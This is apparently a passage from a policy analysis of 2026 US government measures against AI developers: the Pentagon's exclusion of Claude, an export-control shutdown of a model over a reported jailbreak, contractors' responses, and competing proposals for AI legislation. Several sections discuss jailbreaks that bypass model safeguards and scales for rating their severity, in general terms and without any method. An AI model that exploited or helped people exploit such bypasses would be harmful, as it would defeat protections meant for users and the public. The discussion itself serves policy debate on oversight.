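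Training matters because a model can refuse a request that the developer's contract allows. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". Military planners have little use for a model that declines to discuss weapons, but a lower refusal rate could also remove some of the protection that a developer meant to keep after signing. The request alone does not show how far OpenAI changed its model.

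Moving to the new suppliers took longer than the Pentagon had planned. On September 10, about a week after the 180-day removal period ended, Emil Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that the military had moved Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting system, months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

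Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He offered no test results, and he was not a neutral judge because he had written the memo that justified excluding Claude. His criticism of the Pentagon's reliance on a single model does not depend on which model is best. The market leader can change within months, and he called the reliance a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The designation forced the Pentagon to fix the problem quickly, but it could have added suppliers without excluding Anthropic.

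A US official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems would take 20 minutes at home with Claude. The official blamed the government platform, GenAI.mil, rather than the models that replaced Claude. GenAI.mil did not let staff build agents or connect a model to their email, and Claude would have faced the same limits on it.

### Whether developers release models differently

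Two weeks after Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This is the clearest change in a competitor's release practice after June. What had happened to Fable 5 gave OpenAI good reason to cooperate, but the letter was not the only possible cause, because the June order had also just created a voluntary process for early access.

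A staged release does not by itself show government influence. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April on its own initiative, and developers also hold models back to fix faults or save computing capacity. Attributing a delay to the government requires knowing what officials asked for and when the developer had planned to release the model. Those details are usually confidential, and the June order requires officials to protect them.

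Anthropic's practice changed more visibly, because the company promised the government early access and technical help when Commerce lifted the controls. It also proposed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them, according to Bove. If the companies adopt the scale, they and the government may still disagree about how severe a jailbreak is, but they will be using the same measure. They had no common scale in June, when they disagreed about how serious the Amazon bypass was.

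### What contractors did and what their lawyers advised

Military contractors first had to find out where they used Claude. In March, Mayer Brown (2026) advised them to look for supply-chain-risk clauses in their contracts and warned that orders to stop using Anthropic's products could come from a prime contractor as well as from the government. A small supplier might therefore have to replace Claude without an order from the Pentagon. A&O Shearman pointed out that some of these duties continued after Lin's injunction, because the injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation.

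The largest companies said they could cope. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies have large legal departments and other models to choose from. A smaller firm that had built its main product around Claude would have struggled more, particularly if it sold that product to both military and civilian customers.

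After the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling did not require contractors to stop entirely, but a company may find that cheaper than proving that nobody used Claude on a Pentagon project. It is unclear how many contractors have done so.

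Lawyers also expected the dispute to affect how contractors speak and negotiate. Law360's *DOD-Anthropic Fallout Sends Warning Signal to Contractors* described the designation as a message that companies must "fall in line" or face the consequences. In March the law firm Willkie (2026) advised prospective contractors to weigh the reputational and business risks before negotiating with the administration. After the September ruling, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* said that companies might become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

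This is advice and prediction, and none of these accounts names a contractor that kept quiet because of what happened to Anthropic. Such an effect would be hard to observe, since companies rarely disclose a decision not to complain, and contractors had reasons to avoid public arguments with their largest customer long before 2026. The prediction is still plausible because Michael had cited Anthropic's statements to the press in his memo as a reason to distrust the company, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation anyway.

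Some companies were willing to speak up, at least in the spring. Microsoft, which sells a lot of software to the military, submitted its *Proposed Amicus Brief* (2026) to Lin's court the day after Anthropic sued, and trade associations also filed briefs. But Microsoft is much harder for the Pentagon to replace than a typical contractor, and it acted six months before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Other governments after the June shutdown

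The export-control letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere, so an official in Ottawa or London faced the same restrictions as one in Beijing. Allies also waited longer than some Americans to regain access, because Commerce's first list of approved users included only American companies and federal agencies.

The shutdown immediately made access to American models a diplomatic matter. Lutnick discussed it with allies at the G7 summit while his department was still negotiating with Anthropic. Governments that relied on American models for their daily work had reason to look for alternatives, because the shutdown came without warning and was unrelated to how foreign customers used the models.

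Later decisions by foreign governments are hard to attribute to the shutdown because many of those governments were already trying to depend less on American technology. Canada announced about C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in 2024, and the European Commission a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025. A government that bought a French or Canadian model in the autumn of 2026 may have been carrying out an older plan. The purchase would count as an effect of the shutdown only if officials cited the shutdown as a reason or internal documents showed that it had changed their choice.

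The shutdown did not end technical cooperation with Britain. CAISI and the British AI Security Institute published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, three weeks after Fable 5 returned. Their cooperation is weak evidence of how the shutdown affected purchases, because testing agencies can keep working together even if other departments have doubts about what to buy.

### Four abrupt decisions compared

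The table compares the two measures against Anthropic with the cancelled signing of the June order and the removal of Collin Burns from CAISI.

| | Pentagon designation | Export-control letter | Cancelled signing | Burns's removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice given | A three-day ultimatum about the contract; none of the advance notice FASCSA normally requires | A few hours of calls; the letter took effect immediately | Hours before the ceremony | None publicly known; he was out on his fourth day |
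| Published criteria | Two statutes define the risk, but neither mentions a supplier's usage limits | A statute and a regulation, but no threshold for dangerous models | None | None |
| Review available | A district court and the D.C. Circuit | Very limited, because Congress exempted these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act | None | Little, since new federal employees have few appeal rights |
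| Time to resolution | 206 days, from March 3 to the D.C. Circuit's decision on September 25 | 18 days, from June 12 to June 30 | 12 days, from May 21 to June 2 | About a week until Commerce named a successor, who left in July |

In all four cases, the people affected had little time to respond. The published criteria also helped Anthropic less than the table might suggest. Anthropic could read both exclusion statutes in 2025, but it could not tell from them that the Pentagon would apply them to restrictions the Pentagon had already accepted in a contract.

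The times are not directly comparable, because each decision ended differently. The designation went to judges, who had to hear both sides and explain their conclusions. The count is 23 days if it stops at Lin's first injunction instead of the D.C. Circuit's decision, but that injunction did not cover the FASCSA designation. The 206-day figure is not final either, because Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

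The export controls ended much sooner because Anthropic negotiated. It had a strong reason to settle while its newest models were switched off, and it accepted lasting commitments in return. A quick resolution can therefore mean that officials corrected a mistake, or that the company was under too much pressure to wait. Both were probably partly true here, because Anthropic did improve its safeguards but the government never published the evaluation behind the letter.

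The lack of review is also more serious in some cases than in others. A president may change his mind about a draft, and nobody had a legal right to Trump's signature on May 21. Anthropic, by contrast, lost the ability to sell a product it had already released.

These four cases became well known because they were sudden, so they cannot show how the administration usually acts. In July 2026, by contrast, the FTC published its proposed policy on state AI laws and asked for comments before adopting it. The table also leaves out how much harm each decision did and whether officials were right about the danger, so a justified emergency order could have the same entries for notice and review as an unjustified one.

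## Executive discretion or rules made by Congress

Officials sometimes have good reason to act suddenly, so the abruptness of the 2026 decisions does not settle how much discretion they should have. They could keep deciding case by case. An agency such as the Commerce Department could publish a general rule under its existing powers. Or Congress could pass a statute specifying who may restrict a model, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Many critics of ad hoc decisions want a statute, although an agency rule would address some of their complaints much sooner.

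### Why officials might need a free hand

Amodei wants legislation, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he also gives a reason to doubt that it can keep up with AI. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In four years, he writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

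Rules written by agencies can be slow too. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Schneider that his colleagues spent a year discussing the "diffusion rule" on exports of AI chips and models. The rule covered only the international part of the problem. When they updated their controls, companies complained that they could not predict what the government would do next.

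Early rules may also target the wrong problems. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who later backed Anthropic in court, told Mounk that people who try to foresee AI's harms usually guess wrong. He said the European Union's AI Act leaves out many of American voters' current worries. In his view, every AI law contains assumptions about what the technology is and can do, and these stay in force even after they prove wrong. He would rely on existing law and on lawsuits by people harmed by AI, then pass narrow statutes where those fall short.

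This is a better argument against broad early legislation than for ad hoc decisions, which Ball also dislikes. It also assumes that the first harms will be small enough to learn from. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but less so for a model that can help shut down a power grid.

Trump's June order keeps the test for dangerous hacking ability classified. McGuire would prefer public standards, but he thinks the government could work with secret ones because so few companies build these models. Schneider argued that the military knows what a fighter jet can do years before deciding who may buy it, but even a thousand testers may miss what people will do with a model after its release. Officials may therefore have to respond to something nobody knew when they approved the model.

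Congress has also left a gap in the rules on AI. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. If a dangerous model appears before Congress acts, some official will have to decide what to do.

A president can correct an order by signing another, according to the Congressional Research Service guide, but both chambers of Congress must pass any correction to a statute. Kessler defended the controls on Anthropic partly as a step toward objective standards. This suggests that officials can learn from individual cases before they write a rule, though the defence weakens the longer they go without writing one.

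### What discretion costs

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) responded to Trump's cancelled signing in May with a detailed case against governing this way. Both have relevant ties. Frazier, of the University of Texas, and Ball had proposed a similar voluntary review, which they called "kick the tires". Rozenshtein is on leave from the University of Minnesota and now works at Anthropic, according to his biography in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026). He is therefore not a neutral commentator on the decisions against Anthropic, though this does not make his arguments wrong.

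Frazier and Rozenshtein conceded several points to the order's opponents. A 90-day review would delay companies that took part, and CAISI might not have the staff for it, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Officials who help choose which companies get early access can give some an advantage over their competitors. A voluntary scheme can also become the template for a compulsory one. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the threat of cyberattacks justified these drawbacks.

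They also argued that stopping the order would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access to models through private channels, on terms that Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless". After a serious attack, the White House would improvise under political pressure and probably go too far. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days after the article appeared. By then Trump had signed the order, but the access framework was not due until August, so officials had no settled procedure to follow.

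McGuire said that after June every developer had to wonder whether a powerful new model would bring a similar letter "once someone finds some issue somewhere, sometime". He worried about the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies were spending on data centres and equipment, though he did not know how much uncertainty investors would tolerate. Judging by Anthropic's fundraising, they have tolerated a lot so far. Smaller customers may be more cautious, because they cannot easily replace a model that suddenly becomes unavailable.

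In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) calls the June decisions "vibe policymaking". Weaker models had the same vulnerability as Fable 5, and he argues that a government that cannot explain why it restricted only Fable 5 will find it harder to win cooperation next time. He adds that federal incoherence encourages states to write their own laws, the outcome the administration most wants to avoid.

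Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the designation it reviewed. A published standard would not prevent retaliation, but judges could compare the government's decision with it. Ball also sees a danger in official control of how developers train models. People increasingly use these models to express themselves, so such control would affect users' speech as well as companies'.

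Frazier and Rozenshtein say American AI policy came to depend on "whomever the president happened to talk to last". In his call to Trump, Sacks raised serious points, including the fear that voluntary review would become licensing and help China catch up. But Trump didn't have to give anyone who disagreed a chance to respond. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had given him the opposite advice, urging him to make testing mandatory. A hearing or public comment period would at least have collected both sides' arguments and evidence in one place.

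A published agency rule may not outlast the administration that wrote it. The Biden administration had issued its own export controls on AI models, and McGuire said Trump's officials were not enforcing them even as they imposed new ones on Anthropic. Statutes usually last longer, but they also depend on the president to enforce them. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the pause several times.

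### Would a published rule have worked better in June?

The flaw that Amazon reported in Fable 5 tests both cases well, because the danger was uncertain and officials had reason to hurry. Any sensible decision depended on how urgent the fix was, but four days after the letter, McGuire said he could not tell whether it was needed within half a day or could have waited for more discussion.

Bailey proposes a rule that would attach a fixed response to each level of the severity scale Anthropic proposed after the shutdown. The scale resembles the 0-to-10 scores that security specialists give software flaws. At the lowest level, for instance, a bypass might reveal only what other public models already provide, and the developer would have two weeks to repair it. At the highest, a bypass might let any user carry out a serious new attack, and the developer would have to withdraw the model at once.

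| | The June decision | A published severity rule |
|---|---|---|
| What officials need to know | Whether they consider the risk unacceptable; they have published no evaluation | What the bypass adds to other public models, how easily people can repeat it, and how fast the developer can block it |
| What they decide | Whether to require a licence, and for whom | Which severity level applies, and whether an emergency justifies a stronger response |
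| What they tell the developer | No specific details of the concern, by Anthropic's account | The evidence, the level, and the repair that would end the restriction |
| What they tell the public | Mostly unattributed comments to reporters | The level and response at once, and technical details after the repair |
| Who can correct a mistake | Mainly the officials who made it | A separate official within days, and then a court |

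Anthropic's account of Fable 5 would fall at one end of this scale, repair without a shutdown, and the officials' account at the other, immediate withdrawal. A published rule could require officials to run Amazon's prompts through other public models and record the results before choosing a remedy, though the rule itself could not establish which account was right.

Such a rule would also have separated two worries that officials combined in June. The remedy for a gap in the safeguards was to repair it for every user, while the remedy for Chinese access was to cut off particular customers. Neither remedy required Anthropic to check the nationality of everyone in the United States.

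A bad rule could still have done as much damage as the letter. Biden's reporting requirement was based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is no guide to bypasses discovered after release. A rule requiring the withdrawal of any model that produced working attack code might have shut down Fable 5 automatically. A strict scale would also keep forcing useful models off the market if serious bypasses are common. McGuire thinks developers can make such bypasses rare, because models are harder to jailbreak than they were a year or two ago.

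In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth used an emergency exception to skip the notice that FASCSA normally requires, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision. A rule for AI models would also need an emergency exception, since some flaws need immediate action. To keep the exception from replacing the rule, an emergency order could expire after, say, seven days unless a second official reviewed the evidence and renewed it.

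A published rule would probably have produced a better result in June, because officials could have demanded the same repair while most customers kept using the model. Commerce could have written much of the procedure itself, but only Congress could restore fuller judicial review of export decisions. Neither an agency rule nor a statute would help much if the government lacked people who could measure how serious a flaw was.

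### Amodei's outline and its competitors

By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Amodei's outline came on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it an early version and proposes five elements:

1. Developers assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
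2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company waits before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days.
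5. The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a release or stop a company from training a model. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". After June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in that condition, but so does any developer that might receive a similar letter.

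For the fifth element, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research. He now prefers to block models that become dangerously capable without matching safeguards, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Blocking such models would give companies a reason to improve their safeguards, whereas a limit on computing would slow careful and careless developers alike. Parekh describes the combined powers as close to a licence to train. Trump's June order explicitly rejects licensing, so he would have to change his position considerably to sign such a law.

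Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar go much further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, objects that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. A ban leaves officials less room to bargain with individual companies, but someone must still decide whether a system has a forbidden trait. If the list of traits is too broad, it could cover useful models already on sale.

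A statute can also widen executive discretion. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that hinder their AI products. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. Congress would create the power, but each company's treatment would still depend on what officials decided about its application.

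Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) want governments to build capacity before imposing heavy rules. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that some policies improve safety without slowing innovation much. LawAI (2026) summarizes their plan as quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers that governments may need later. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that competent agencies take years to create. Rozenshtein also has a tie to LawAI, where he was a visiting senior fellow when he interviewed them in June (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*).

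| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | How someone can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | A government agency, helped by licensed testers | The start of training or internal use; capabilities that outrun safeguards | A defined administrative process, still to be drafted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress sets the ban; officials apply it | Superintelligence or a listed precursor trait | Court challenges to enforcement |
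| SANDBOX Act | The agency responsible for the rule | A company's request for a waiver | An appeal to the White House science office if the agency refuses |
| Bailey's severity scale | Officials named in advance | The measured severity of a flaw | A form of recourse stated in advance |
| Winter and Bullock's plan | Agencies that Congress strengthens now | New evidence about capabilities and risks | Depends on the powers Congress creates |

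Winter and Bullock's plan fits the uncertainty best, but officials could use a new power "for later" in ways Congress did not foresee unless Congress writes its limits at the same time. In 2026, officials used old, broadly worded statutes against Anthropic in ways that Congress had probably not foreseen. Information-gathering is a safer place to start. After the summer's incidents, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious cases. Officials would learn more from these than from voluntary reports, without immediately gaining control over releases.

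The companies disagree about how binding the rules should be. On the day Amodei published his outline, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes, but Parekh notes that they named no government role or means of enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a federal framework that OpenAI had published earlier, and found that OpenAI had described the preemption of state laws much more fully than the thresholds, tests and assessors needed to make a federal system work.

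Amodei wants federal law to set mainly a minimum that states may exceed, which conflicts with the White House framework on state laws. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the statute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but would let Congress override states on more ordinary matters such as content labels.

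### Is Anthropic asking for rules that hurt its competitors?

Sacks called Amodei's outline "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of tests and audits, while companies making many small, customized models cannot. A hypothetical $5 million audit would equal about 0.015 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but a tenth of the annual revenue of a start-up earning $50 million.

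In October Sacks criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill classed models as frontier models if they were trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he predicted the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That is plausible, because more companies will reach a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. But Sacks also said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so part of his objection is about which companies the bill would cover.

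New York sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen note. A revenue threshold would miss such models. A test of what a model can do would be more accurate, if small companies could afford it.

LawAI has proposed one way to keep that cost down. A safety rule would take effect only after the commerce secretary found that an automated system could determine whether the rule covered a model. In LawAI's example, the system could misclassify no more than 1 percent of models, and each evaluation could cost no more than $10,000. LawAI acknowledges that a secretary opposed to regulation could delay the finding.

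Some writers who do not oppose regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the commercial race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei answers that self-regulation cannot work if even one company defects. His plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an unusual request from a company that only wanted to burden others.

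Motives are a poor guide to a rule's effects. A waiting period might protect the leading company by slowing everyone, or let a competitor catch up while the leader waits. Legislators can assess a rule's effects by asking whom it burdens and whom it exempts. Companies can also capture a government that has no rules, by getting a sympathetic adviser to call the president. Sacks, who held hundreds of technology investments while advising Trump, made such a call in May.

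### What Congress can do without Trump's signature

Democrats will control both chambers in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. A bill also becomes law if he neither signs nor returns it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that a bipartisan override was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the results of doing nothing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce a lighter law.

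Congress can investigate without the president's signature. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held that Congress may compel private citizens to testify when it needs information to legislate. A committee majority could therefore subpoena Amazon's report on Fable 5 and Anthropic's records of the calls on June 12. It could also demand any government evaluation from before the letter and question Lutnick about Section 4817. The members who wrote to the administration about the letter in June and August could only ask for answers.

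Congress has a harder time compelling officials than companies to provide information. Officials can claim that the president's need for confidential advice protects their records, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute those who refuse. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. A frontier model could be several generations out of date by the end of such a dispute. The intelligence committees could get some answers sooner by examining the classified hacking benchmark in closed session.

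Congress can also ask its own auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to compare how agencies treated similar models. The GAO can recommend changes but cannot impose them, and its reviews take time. LawAI reports that the GAO convened 12 specialists on AI and privacy in January 2025 and made two recommendations to the White House budget office in March 2026.

The Senate has more direct control over appointments. It can refuse to confirm a new national cyber director or head of the export-control bureau until the nominee promises written standards, though it does not confirm the director of CAISI. Either chamber can also set up its own AI committee, and according to Parekh, some senators want one.

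Congress also has leverage through spending. It can refuse to fund an activity, but a spending bill that orders the administration to do something still needs Trump's signature or a veto override. Democrats could put a notice requirement for model restrictions into a defence or spending bill that he needs. Trump would then have to accept the requirement or veto the whole bill. Democrats would have to decide how long to hold up other government business over AI.
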